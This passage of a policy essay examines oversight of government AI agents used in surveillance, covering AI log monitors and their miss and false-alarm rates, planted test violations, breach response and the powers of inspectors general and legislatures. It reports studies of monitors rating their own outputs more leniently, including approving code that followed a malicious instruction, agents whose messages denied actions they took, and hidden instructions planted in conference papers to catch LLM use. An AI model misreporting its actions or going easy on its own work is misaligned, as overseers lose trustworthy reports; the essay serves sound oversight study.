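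Other judges have the opposite fault and miss violations. In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026), a committee of three current models from different companies reviewed 30 runs of an agent. Human annotators found violations in five of the runs, and the committee caught one of them. It agreed with the humans on 24 of the 30 runs, while a reviewer who approved everything would have agreed on 25. Thirty runs are too few for a precise estimate, but an agency should ask a supplier what share of violations a monitor catches rather than accept an overall accuracy figure.

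The last column applies each judge's false-alarm rate to the day's 20,000 sensitive searches:

| Test | Violations caught | Proper cases wrongly flagged | False alarms a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PROBE* | 90% | 73% | About 14,700 |
| *Remembering More*, confidentiality | 98% | 12% | About 2,400 |
| *Remembering More*, authorisation | 86% | 3.3% | About 660 |
| *Verifiable Agent Insurance*, committee of three | 20% | 8% | About 1,600 |

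These rates would probably be lower in ordinary government work, because researchers tend to choose cases that are hard to judge, but they would have to be much lower to match the example.

Ordinary software can do much of the review without an AI judge. It can check whether an approval field is empty or whether a search returned more than 25 US persons, and it will get the same answer each time. A model is more useful for questions that require reading, such as whether a sentence reveals someone's illness. *PROBE* suggests that a better judge, calibrated against human judgments, could find real violations that fixed checks miss. A person should still decide whether each case the judge flags is a breach.

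Log reviewers, whether human or AI, also have to check what the agent did, not just what it wrote. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested agents on a bank's conduct rules and examined 287 episodes in which an agent broke one. In 26% of them, two AI judges agreed that the agent's message to the customer denied the action it had taken. Sometimes the agent had already listed a withdrawal when it corrected its date calculation halfway through the message. Someone who read only the conversation would have recorded a correct refusal.

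### Errors that models share

If the same model does the work and reviews it, a single misunderstanding can cause both a violation and the failure to notice it. Suppose the model inferred that the port worker was having chemotherapy and told the analyst, because it interpreted the ban on reporting health as covering only medical records. It would probably approve the answer on review for the same reason.

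Models can also be more lenient about work that appears to be their own. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate actions such as code changes and the disclosure of confidential emails. The models tended to rate an action as safer or more correct if it appeared as their own earlier reply than if a user presented it in a new conversation. In one test, a monitor would rate a working piece of code above a faulty one 99% of the time, but this fell to 89% when it rated code it had just written in the same reply. In another setting, monitors were five times as likely to approve code that followed a malicious instruction if the code appeared to be their own.

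Telling a model that it had written the code did not alone produce this effect, so the agency can avoid much of the problem by giving the reviewing model each log entry in a new conversation. Khullar and colleagues also found that the bias was weak or absent when models rated work by people or other models. A monitor can therefore pass a test built from such work and still do worse when reviewing its own output.

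A second model helps less than one might expect because models' mistakes can overlap. Two reviewers who each miss 10% of violations will together miss only 1% if their mistakes are unrelated, but still 10% if they make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between accurate models, and between models with the same developer or architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities improve.

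*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together. Between human forecasters, the correlation is usually 0.1 to 0.3. Forecasting is a different task from applying a surveillance rule, so the correlation may be smaller in log review. Still, an agency should use a reviewing model from a different developer and have people read a sample of what it clears.

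Whoever writes the monitor's instructions decides what it looks for. If the analyst's commander can edit them, he can remove the line about political views or raise the threshold until the alerts he dislikes stop. The agency should control changes to these instructions as strictly as changes to the main model's filters. It should also keep alerts that reviewers dismiss, because a pattern of dismissals may be the only sign that someone is protecting a programme.

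### Planted violations and second readings

An agency can test how well its reviewers catch violations by planting some. Without telling the reviewers, the inspector general could use test accounts to run improper searches about invented people, then count how many the reviewers find. Running real searches is better than adding false entries to the log afterwards, because it tests the whole process, including whether the system records the searches.

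More tests give a more precise estimate of how often reviewers catch violations. If reviewers find nine of ten planted violations, their true success rate could be from about 60% to 98%. If they find 90 of 100, the range narrows to about 83% to 94%. The tests should cover each important kind of breach, since a reviewer who catches every missing approval may never notice an inference that someone is ill. They should also include legitimate searches that look suspicious, to measure how often reviewers accuse someone wrongly.

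A planted item can also catch misuse directly. Organisers of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning embedded instructions in papers sent to reviewers, some of whom worked under a policy against sharing papers with a language model. The instructions told any language model given the paper to include two phrases in its output, chosen from about 170,000. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) reports that the scheme was designed to have about a one in 10,000 chance of producing even one false positive across some 53,000 reviews, but it could detect only some kinds of violation. An agency could similarly put an invented citizen's file in its databases and investigate anyone who opened it. That would catch staff who browse through files, but not an analyst who looks up only her landlord.

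A second, independent review helps find violations that the first reviewer missed. The second reviewer reads a random sample of both cleared and confirmed cases without seeing the first decisions. The overlap between their findings gives a rough estimate of how many violations both missed. Suppose the first reviewer found 18 violations and the second found 15, with 12 on both lists. The second reviewer found two-thirds of the violations that the first one found. If her 15 are also two-thirds of all violations, the total is 22 or 23. Together they found 21, so one or two are probably still undetected.

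This estimate assumes that the two reviewers make unrelated mistakes. Two colleagues with the same training, or two similar models, may miss the same kind of breach, and the real total will then be higher than the estimate.

### Search terms that nobody kept up to date

The General Services Administration (GSA) has long had trouble with a much simpler monitor, an automated keyword search. In 2014 its inspector general found that staff with no need to see personal information could open it in the agency's Google system. GSA responded with automated searches for 47 keywords. According to the inspector general's *Personally Identifiable Information Unprotected in GSA's Cloud Computing Environment* (2015), 42 of these came from a list the auditors had brainstormed and never meant to be complete. The searches flagged more than 10,000 documents, and by early November 2014 nobody had begun reviewing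 them.

In October 2026 the inspector general again reported on the agency's Google Drive. In a limited search, auditors found 116 sensitive files that every GSA user and contractor could open. More than half contained information about the physical security of buildings. FedScoop's *GSA exposed sensitive information to all agency users on Google Drive* reports that GSA had spent $7.8 million on a tool meant to detect such exposures.

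About a third of the files the tool had missed contained "for official use only" or a variant, which its search terms did not catch. The tool also could not handle files larger than 15 megabytes. GSA was supposed to review the search terms every year, but it could not show that it had fully completed a review in any year from 2015 to 2024. Records for five of those years were missing, and the people who had handled the reviews had left the agency.

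GSA's chief information officer said the files had not been exposed outside the agency and there was no sign of malicious intent. He agreed with the recommendations and, according to MeriTalk's *DHS Breach and GSA Audit Highlight Risks to Personnel and Operations*, described significant corrections made during the audit.

The tool was still running, so GSA would have passed a check that only confirmed it had a monitor. A planted file marked "for official use only" would have exposed the gap within days. An AI monitor can go out of date in the same way when the agency adds a database, changes the main model or rewrites a rule. The agency should run new planted tests after each of these changes, and someone outside the technology office should receive the results.

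It also helps to assign the review to a post that will survive a reorganisation. In another part of GSA, the division that checked contract files stopped doing so after the agency's 2025 reorganisation, according to FedScoop's *Government's landlord scrutinized for its handling of sensitive contracting information*.

### What to do after finding a breach

Alerts achieve little if nobody acts on them. The Federal Reserve OIG's *The Board Needs a More Robust Insider Risk Management Program* (2026) describes an employee at the US central bank who was preparing to leave in 2022. In little over a month, the employee triggered more than 8,000 data-loss alerts and uploaded 45 gigabytes to an unsecured cloud service. The technology division raised concerns, but the activity continued, including emails with files to recipients in China. Four offices met to discuss it but took no action because the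 employee's own division had decided the activity was routine work.

A written sequence would leave less room for that. In the analyst's case, a reviewer has found that inquiry 417 returned records about 31 US persons without the approval required for more than 25. The reviewer has also found that the model reported that a man was probably receiving chemotherapy.

1. **Preserve the records.** The reviewer first secures the log, the draft, the email to the commander, the filter settings and the model version. She does this before anyone warns the analyst. She also looks for earlier alerts about the same people, including dismissed ones. In a second Federal Reserve case, managers and reviewers handled years of incidents separately and excused or dismissed several, according to FedScoop's *Fed employee repeatedly removed sensitive files, watchdog finds*. The employee then triggered 279 alerts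 in the last 90 days before retiring.
2. **Suspend access.** The analyst loses the ability to search for US persons while the investigation lasts, but keeps access to unrelated urgent work. Her agent's account needs suspending too, or it may continue the task without her. Someone outside her division should decide, and should treat the suspension as a precaution rather than a punishment.
3. **Assess the harm.** The investigators establish whom the breach affected, who saw the results and what decisions relied on them. The privacy office should sign the assessment. After a member of the DOGE team at the Treasury sent an unencrypted file about 350 people to another agency, officials called the disclosure low risk. They could not give GAO any document showing that their privacy office agreed, as FedScoop's *DOGE duo ducked security rules during Treasury stint, GAO finds* reports.
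4. **Correct or delete the results.** Staff remove the sentence about chemotherapy from the draft, the commander's email and any report that repeated it. They also correct any decision that relied on it. The investigators keep one sealed copy as evidence.
5. **Notify the people affected.** A useful notice tells the port worker what the agency disclosed, when, and to whom. After its 2014 breach, GSA emailed about 600 of the 907 people it had identified, without saying what information had been exposed or for how long. About 300 had still heard nothing two months later. The email assured people that their information "never went outside the GSA firewall", but GSA OIG pointed out that the agency could not trace who had opened a document more than 180 days earlier. If a notice would spoil an open inquiry, the agency can delay it until a fixed date.
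6. **Discipline.** The penalty should depend on intent and on any attempt to hide the breach. The analyst never asked about the man's health, so her main fault was probably to forward the answer. Investigators should finish the case even if she resigns. The Federal Reserve OIG found that one employee who left after serious concerns had later been considered for jobs at two regional Reserve Banks.
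7. **Report outside the agency.** The rule should set the threshold for a report in advance, and the report should not wait for the disciplinary case to end. At the Federal Reserve, three of the four programmes that handled such incidents had no uniform guidance on when to refer one to the inspector general or the police.
8. **Stop the use if the fault is systemic.** The software let the analyst's search run past 25 people, and the filter missed the chemotherapy. Both faults could affect every analyst in the office. The agency should switch off these searches, check old logs for the same failures, and restart only after the system passes planted tests.

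### When superiors ordered the misuse

The sequence works if the people in charge want the misuse to end. If the commander ordered the profile, or the head of the agency wants more profiles like it, each step gives that person a chance to protect the programme.

| Step | How superiors can defeat it | What makes that harder |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve records | Erase the log as routine disposal before an investigation opens | A copy already held outside the agency |
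| Suspend access | Restore the account, or give the task to another analyst | A block on the whole inquiry that only an outsider can lift |
| Assess harm | Have their own staff call the harm minor | A written assessment that also goes to the inspector general |
| Correct or delete | Keep a private copy, or delete the evidence along with the results | A sealed copy in the inspector general's hands |
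| Notify | Classify the notice or keep extending the delay | An outside official who must approve each extension |
| Discipline | Blame the analyst, or punish whoever reported her | A log entry naming the person who authorised the search |
| Report outside | Describe the breach as a risk, so that no deadline starts | A duty that begins with suspicion and falls on the reviewer |
| Stop the use | Issue a waiver or a secret legal opinion permitting it | Automatic delivery of both to an outside body |

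Software can copy each log entry elsewhere as it is made, so preserving the records is the only step the agency can complete before superiors know there is anything to stop. The other seven steps require someone to make a decision after the breach is discovered. A commander may reverse the honest decisions of a reviewer who works for him, so she needs a lawful way to take the evidence to someone he does not control.

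## Giving inspectors, courts and legislators the means to check

When an official orders misuse, it needs to be checked by people who do not depend on that official for their jobs, budgets or access to records. Which bodies qualify depends on how senior the official is. If the analyst's commander invented an inquiry to have a citizen profiled, the agency's inspector general can investigate the commander. If the head of the agency wanted the profile, the inspector general is in a weaker position, because some agency heads can block an investigation on national security grounds. If the President wanted it, he can dismiss the inspector general, which leaves oversight to the courts, Congress and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress.

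### What the American bodies can demand

| Body | What it may demand | What can stand in its way | Whether it can stop a programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector general | Its own agency's records; documents from companies, by subpoena | The Secretary of Defense and some other agency heads can block an inquiry, though Congress must hear of it | No; it recommends changes and refers crimes to prosecutors |
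| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Executive-branch records on counterterrorism | It has no right to records of covert action | No; it advises and reports |
| Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court | Whatever it needs to decide an application | It has no investigators and depends on the government's account | Yes, by refusing or limiting permission |
| Congressional intelligence committees | Reports that keep them "fully and currently informed"; documents and testimony, by subpoena | The President can confine news of some covert action to eight leaders; agencies can delay or claim executive privilege | Only if Congress passes a law or withholds money |
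| GAO | Agency records, if necessary by suing | It cannot sue for records of activities the President designates as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence | No |

Only the court, which rules on surveillance under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, can stop a programme by itself, but it may never hear of the analyst's search. If her office bought the citizen's travel records from a data broker, or already held them, nobody has to apply to the court before a model searches them.

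Inspectors general have the broadest reach. More than 70 federal agencies have one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *SBA's Office of Inspector General and Its Relationship with Congress* (2026). An inspector general who finds an especially serious problem can report it to the agency head, who must pass the report to Congress within seven days. Such a report puts pressure on the agency mainly because it could become public, which is less likely when the material is classified.

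An oversight body may see much more than the public does, even if it cannot stop anything. GAO found 126 active uses of AI at the IRS as of June 2025. The public inventory could omit 65 of them because they were too sensitive or were exempt research projects.

The privacy board's influence has depended on persuading Congress. In 2014 it concluded that the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records lacked a sound legal basis. The NSA could have continued the collection, but Congress ended it by statute the following year.

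### Dismissals and the rulings on them

On 24 January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email, including those at the Pentagon, the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) and the Small Business Administration (SBA). A 2022 law requires the President to give Congress 30 days' notice and specific reasons before removing an inspector general, and Trump had given neither. Judge Ana Reyes ruled in September 2025 that the dismissals broke the law, but she did not reinstate the eight inspectors who had sued, partly because the President could give the notice and dismiss them again.

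On that reasoning, the 2022 law can delay a dismissal by a month but can't prevent it. The inspectors general's offices kept working, and those at VA and the SBA criticised their agencies' handling of AI in 2026. But those reports were about missing safeguards, which no president had much reason to hide. They don't show whether a new inspector general, knowing that the last one was dismissed, would expose a surveillance programme that the White House wanted.

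The privacy board has five seats and needs three members for a quorum. In January 2025 Trump removed its three Democrats, which left one member. Two of the three sued, and Judge Reggie Walton ruled for them in May 2025. The government appealed.

The government argues that the President can remove a board member without giving a reason because the board's statute does not say he needs one. But the original 2004 law placed the board inside the President's own office and had members serve at his pleasure, and Congress later dropped both provisions. Mathur-Ashton (2026) reports in *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump* that the members' lawyer told an appeals panel in November that these changes signalled an intent to keep the board independent. James (2026) writes in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* that the outcome of the case could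 affect other agencies too.

The members' reading better explains the change in the statute, since moving the board out of the President's office would achieve little if he could still remove all its members at will. Whatever the court decides, Congress could settle the question for the future by amending the statute to protect members from removal.

The intelligence committees have also lost some leverage. Senate confirmation hearings are one of the few occasions when a future intelligence director has to answer questions in public. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Intelligence director hearing cancelled as Trump pushes for controversial voter bill* that the choice of Bill Pulte as acting director derailed a vote on the surveillance law in June. The cancelled hearing then guaranteed that Pulte would take over that Friday as acting director, a role that does not require the Senate's consent.

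GAO is better protected, because its head serves a single 15-year term and the President cannot dismiss him. But the last term ended in December 2025, which let the President choose a successor with the Senate's consent.

### Britain, Canada and the Netherlands

Britain puts approval and inspection in the same office. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister issues a warrant for intrusive surveillance, and a current or former senior judge must normally approve it before it takes effect. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner leads these judges and a team of inspectors, and agency staff must give them the documents and help they need. The Prime Minister can remove the commissioner only if both Houses of Parliament agree, except in a few cases such as bankruptcy or imprisonment.

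Combining inspection with warrant approval gives inspectors leverage. A commissioner who dislikes what the inspectors find can refuse the next warrant, which is how the commissioner put pressure on MI5 in 2019. The same power gives an agency a reason to hide problems from the commissioner, as the warning to MI5's board in 2018 showed.

Canada assigns approval and review to separate bodies. The Intelligence Commissioner, a retired judge, approves certain ministerial authorisations in advance. The National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) examines conduct afterwards, but cannot order anyone to stop an activity. It may review national security work in any department, so it can follow a case from the intelligence service to the police or the military. It is entitled to see everything except cabinet secrets, including operational files and legal advice. It could therefore read the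 secret legal opinion that most other reviewers of the analyst's profile could not see.

The Netherlands also has two oversight committees. The TIB rules on the minister's permission before the intelligence services use their most intrusive powers, and its refusal is binding. The CTIVD reviews operations while they are under way and afterwards. The services complained that prior approval was too slow for operations against hackers, who change servers within hours. A temporary law of 2024 moved part of the checking to the CTIVD, which can now order the services to stop some of these operations. The services can appeal to the highest administrative court.

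That arrangement suits AI agents better than the American one. Nobody can approve each of an agent's searches in advance, because the searches aren't known in advance. A reviewer who can watch the operation and stop it needs to predict less. Prior approval also tends to apply when an agency collects data, whereas a model can do most of its harm with data the agency already holds. Britain covers part of this gap by requiring warrants to keep and examine bulk sets of personal data.

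Overseers in all three countries have published much less about frontier models than their powers allow. In 2022 the CTIVD reported on tools that automatically search open sources, including commercial tools that draw on very large collections of personal data, and found the safeguards inadequate. In early 2026 NSIRA began a review of how Canada's security agencies use and govern AI. The British commissioner has a Technology Advisory Panel, which the 2016 Act set up to advise on how new technology affects surveillance powers and privacy.

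### What inspectors found on AI in 2026

Clinical staff at VA can use two general-purpose chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft's Copilot Chat, with patients' information. VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) found that staff were using them to draft medical notes without the safeguards that VA applies to a similar tool.

Ambient AI Scribe, a tool similar to the chat tools, listens to an appointment and drafts the note. VA classes it as high-impact, so the department must test it, assess its effects and monitor it. VA did not class the chat tools that way, and its leaders compared them to search engines. The inspectors called the comparison flawed because a chat tool writes new text, such as an entry in a patient's record, while a search engine finds links. In an app where staff shared prompts, 79 of the 135 prompts were clinical, and 56 of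 those 79 were for writing notes.

VA could not measure how widely staff used the tools for clinical work, and it did not label notes written with them. The inspectors searched the department's patient safety system, which receives about 180,000 reports a year, and found no mention of AI. The lack of reports is weak evidence of safety, since someone reporting a wrong dose may not know that a chatbot drafted the note behind it. In a study of AI-written notes that VA OIG cites, the hallucination rate was 1.5%, and 44% of the hallucinations could have affected diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected.

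A reader of VA's public inventory could not have found this problem. The inventory labels 215 of its 367 AI uses high-impact, according to Military Times' *VA inventory report reveals 367 AI systems operating in healthcare* (2026). A spokesman said VA monitors all high-impact uses in operation and discontinues any that cannot comply. His assurance did not cover the chat tools because they lacked the label.

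VA OIG published a first warning in January 2026, and VA's AI leaders then added the patient safety centre to one of their committees. In response to the full report in June, VA agreed to the recommendations, one only in principle, and set a target date of April 2027. Staff could keep using the tools in the meantime.

The Treasury's inspector general for tax administration examined five high-impact AI uses that help the IRS choose which cases to work on. ExecutiveGov (2026) reports that two had no documented impact assessment, and that the IRS had assessed the other three under guidance that predated the current rules. Four of the five had no records of data-quality testing. Staff said they had checked the data and found it fit for use. They may well have done so, but there was no record to confirm it, as with Helms's unwritten order to destroy the toxin. All five uses drew on a database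 whose web page warned users not to rely on it instead of the original systems for operational decisions.

IRS managers acknowledged that better records would help but "did not prioritize" them, according to the inspector general, quoted in FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*. The agency promised to complete the missing assessments by November 2026. IRS policy also calls for independent reviews of every high-impact use.

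The SBA had done less. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* reports that the agency's inspector general found it had no finished AI strategy, no policy on generative AI and no process for identifying high-impact uses, and that its AI governance board had never met. GAO had found in May that the SBA did not consistently report its AI uses publicly.

The SBA's inventory did not list a pilot with the software company Palantir to detect fraud in pandemic loans. Managers told the inspector general that the pilot was not high-impact, although it could flag a borrower's loan as fraudulent. The inspector general disagreed. In July, the agency moved the project into a new phase to "surface data and leads" and support criminal enforcement (SBA, 2026). A borrower could therefore come under criminal investigation because of a system missing from the public inventory.

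In all three agencies, the inspectors compared the paperwork with what staff were doing, which an outsider reading the inventories could not do. But these were civilian uses, and nobody seems to have been hiding anything. An inspector investigating directed misuse on a classified network would need more than interviews and documents that managers hand over.

### What an overseer of AI needs

Suppose a colleague tells the inspector general that the commander's inquiry is a sham. Every field in the log looks valid, so an inspector has to examine what happened before and after the search. She might find that the commander opened the inquiry 15 minutes before the first prompt, that no report of a crime or threat preceded the inquiry, and that afterwards nobody interviewed a witness or did anything except profile the citizen. These facts wouldn't prove the inquiry was a sham, but together they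 would give her good grounds to question the commander under oath.

An inspector needs access to the audit log without having to ask for it. If she asks an office for the records of one inquiry, the office learns whom she is investigating and can prepare. She can search privately if a full copy of the log is kept on a computer that the agency does not run. She also needs the inquiry files, because the log alone would not show whether anything had prompted the inquiry.

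To find out whether the model would do the same for anyone else, she has to test the version the analysts use, with the same filters and standing instructions, because the public version may refuse requests that a government version accepts. She can use invented people in the test, as with planted violations.

An inspector should automatically receive the contract, any waivers and any secret legal opinions, because she cannot ask for a document that she doesn't know exists, such as an unannounced DHS waiver.

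Reading all this takes people who understand both surveillance law and software. Justice Department lawyers discovered the FBI's uncounted filter by watching staff use the system, but an engineer might have found it sooner by reading the code. People with both skills also need security clearances, which can take many months, and the government they are supposed to check decides who gets one. Oversight bodies should start recruiting before they need to investigate a scandal.

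Finally, the colleague needs a safe way to report the sham. A federal employee in an intelligence agency can take an "urgent concern" to the inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it seems credible. The agency head then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence held back a complaint about Trump's call with Ukraine's president, after Justice Department lawyers advised that it did not count as an urgent concern. The inspector general told the committees the complaint existed, so they knew to demand it.

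A better rule would require the inspector general to send credible complaints directly to the committees, with a copy to the agency head. Protection against reprisals also needs to be stronger. Retaliation is illegal, but an intelligence employee who suffers it generally has to complain to inspectors general instead of suing in court. An employee who doubts that protection may prefer to stay anonymous, but this has become harder in the armed forces. In September 2025 Hegseth announced changes to the military's complaints system that he said would end anonymous complaints.

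The channel should also cover the AI company's engineers inside a command, who risk losing both a clearance and a customer by speaking up.

### OpenAI's offer to the overseers

In August 2026 OpenAI, an AI supplier, offered to pay for some of this. Its *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026) promises oversight bodies in democracies $5 million in training, technical support and credits for OpenAI products over the next year. The company will also help them pilot tools for examining the inputs, outputs and tool use behind a government decision that involved AI. OpenAI says it has no oversight role itself.

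OpenAI is right that oversight bodies lack tools and expertise, and it proposes to help them examine the right records. But the $5 million it offers is a small sum, equal to 2.5% of the ceiling on its 2025 prototype agreement with the Pentagon. If 50 bodies shared the money equally, each would get $100,000, some of it in credits that can only buy OpenAI's products.

Dependence on a supplier is a bigger concern than the amount. If an inspector used an OpenAI model to review the Pentagon's use of OpenAI models, the reviewing model might share the errors she was trying to find. She might also hesitate to criticise a company that trains her staff. When the credits run out, her office would have to pay for the tools or rebuild its methods.

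OpenAI partly addresses this by saying that participating institutions will keep control of the evidence and findings, and that the tools will work with other companies' models "where feasible". An overseer could turn "where feasible" into a firm requirement by accepting only tools that run on its own computers and by testing a second company's model on the same planted violations. It should also pay for the tools from its own budget once the pilot ends.

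VA's inspectors have already had to deal with this problem. The team that examined Copilot Chat used it to go through interview transcripts and documents, as Graham (2026) also reports in *VA watchdog uses AI to help compile healthcare facility audits*. The inspectors used standard prompts that colleagues had reviewed, checked the output against the original material and disclosed all this in the report. Those precautions should catch an invented quotation, but they are less likely to catch a relevant passage that the model left out unless someone also reads a sample of the transcripts in full.

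The programme cannot give inspectors access to an agency's logs, which only the agency or Congress can provide. Without logs, an inspector has nothing to analyse, however good her software is. OpenAI could help more by asking the Pentagon to release the redacted "System Oversight" section of their contract than by donating credits.

### The Banks–Gillibrand bill

*Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a bill on the commercial models the Pentagon buys, proposed in October 2026 by Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat. The bill would give the Secretary of Defense 180 days to write reporting rules for companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more.

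The companies would have to disclose who has access to their models' weights, along with any sabotage, evasion of safeguards or unprompted autonomous action. They would report national security incidents, such as a theft of weights, within 72 hours of discovery, and serious vulnerabilities or worrying behaviour by a model within seven days of finding them to be material. They would certify at least every 90 days that their information was still accurate.

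These rules name actors, thresholds and deadlines, so compliance can be checked. They would have helped in a case like the Medicare breach, which OpenAI took about four weeks to report. But the company sends its reports to the Pentagon. The bill is about whether the military can trust its suppliers, and Banks presents it as a way to stop insider threats and protect America's lead in AI. If the Pentagon itself misused a model, the bill as described would not require anyone to tell Congress.

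A short amendment could change that by requiring each report to go to the inspector general and the armed services and intelligence committees at the same time. Another could require companies to report any uses they can see that appear to breach their contracts. The second would meet more resistance, because the Pentagon has just fought Anthropic over a supplier's right to judge its operations.

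The bill will lapse if it has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to introduce it again. Bills on military matters often become law as part of the yearly defence act, which would be the most likely route for this one.

### What civil-liberties groups want

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, objects more broadly. In testimony to a House subcommittee in June, its analyst Matthew Guariglia opposed any use of generative AI for mass surveillance. Guariglia (2026) argues that people used to be protected because tracking one person took a lot of work. A model can now infer that someone attends a particular mosque from website visits, social media posts and a phone's location. If the model is wrong, secrecy may keep the public and lawmakers from finding out.

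He wants Congress to have more access to information about what the administration is doing, and to write a statute on classification, which the executive branch now largely controls. He also wants meaningful judicial oversight of surveillance. EFF supports the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would stop the government from buying digital data it would otherwise need a warrant to collect. The House passed the bill 219 to 199 in 2024, but it did not become law.

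That last proposal would help most in the analyst's case. Her office can now buy the travel records without giving a judge a reason. If the law required a warrant, the office would have to justify the search to a court before the model received the data. The requirement would not cover records the agency already holds lawfully, so a reviewer would still have to check what the model did with those.

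A classification statute would be slower to take effect and harder to draft, but it would address the problem that the executive branch decides what is secret and so can decide how much of an overseer's report anyone gets to read. Guariglia adds that excessive protection for companies' commercial information has the same effect, and this matters more for AI than it did for older surveillance because the government buys the models from private firms.

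### Secrecy and workload

Officials object that each additional person who reads a secret might leak it. A central copy of an agency's prompts would also be a valuable target for foreign spies, and allies may share less if another country's inspectors could see their intelligence. These worries are reasonable, and officials can raise them without having anything to hide.

Governments already give outsiders access to highly classified material. The surveillance court, the intelligence committees and NSIRA all handle it, and the Church Committee examined some of the CIA's most sensitive operations. An overseer can also keep most of the log encrypted and open the full text only for the cases she samples or investigates. If an ally forbids the agency to share its intelligence further, the agency can seal those passages and record that it has done so, and the overseer can then ask the ally's own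 reviewers to look. She should not accept a rule that lets the office under investigation decide, case by case, what is too secret for her to see.

The other common objection is workload. OpenAI writes that manual oversight "cannot scale", and a small office plainly can't read 20 million exchanges a day, but it can read a sample of the sensitive ones. In the earlier example, 20,000 of the day's exchanges were sensitive searches, and 20 of those broke a rule. Ten people who each read 80 searches a day, at five minutes per search, would cover 16,000 in a month of 20 working days. If they recognised every violation, they could expect to find about 16. That would be enough to distinguish a violation rate of one in 1,000 from one in 100, and to check whether the agency's own reviewers had caught the same cases.

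Oversight also takes up the time of the people under review, as some FBI officials complained. Agencies can reduce this burden by giving every authorised overseer the same copy of the log, so analysts don't have to answer the same questions twice. Ten reviewers would cost a few million dollars a year, compared with AI agreements worth up to $200 million each.
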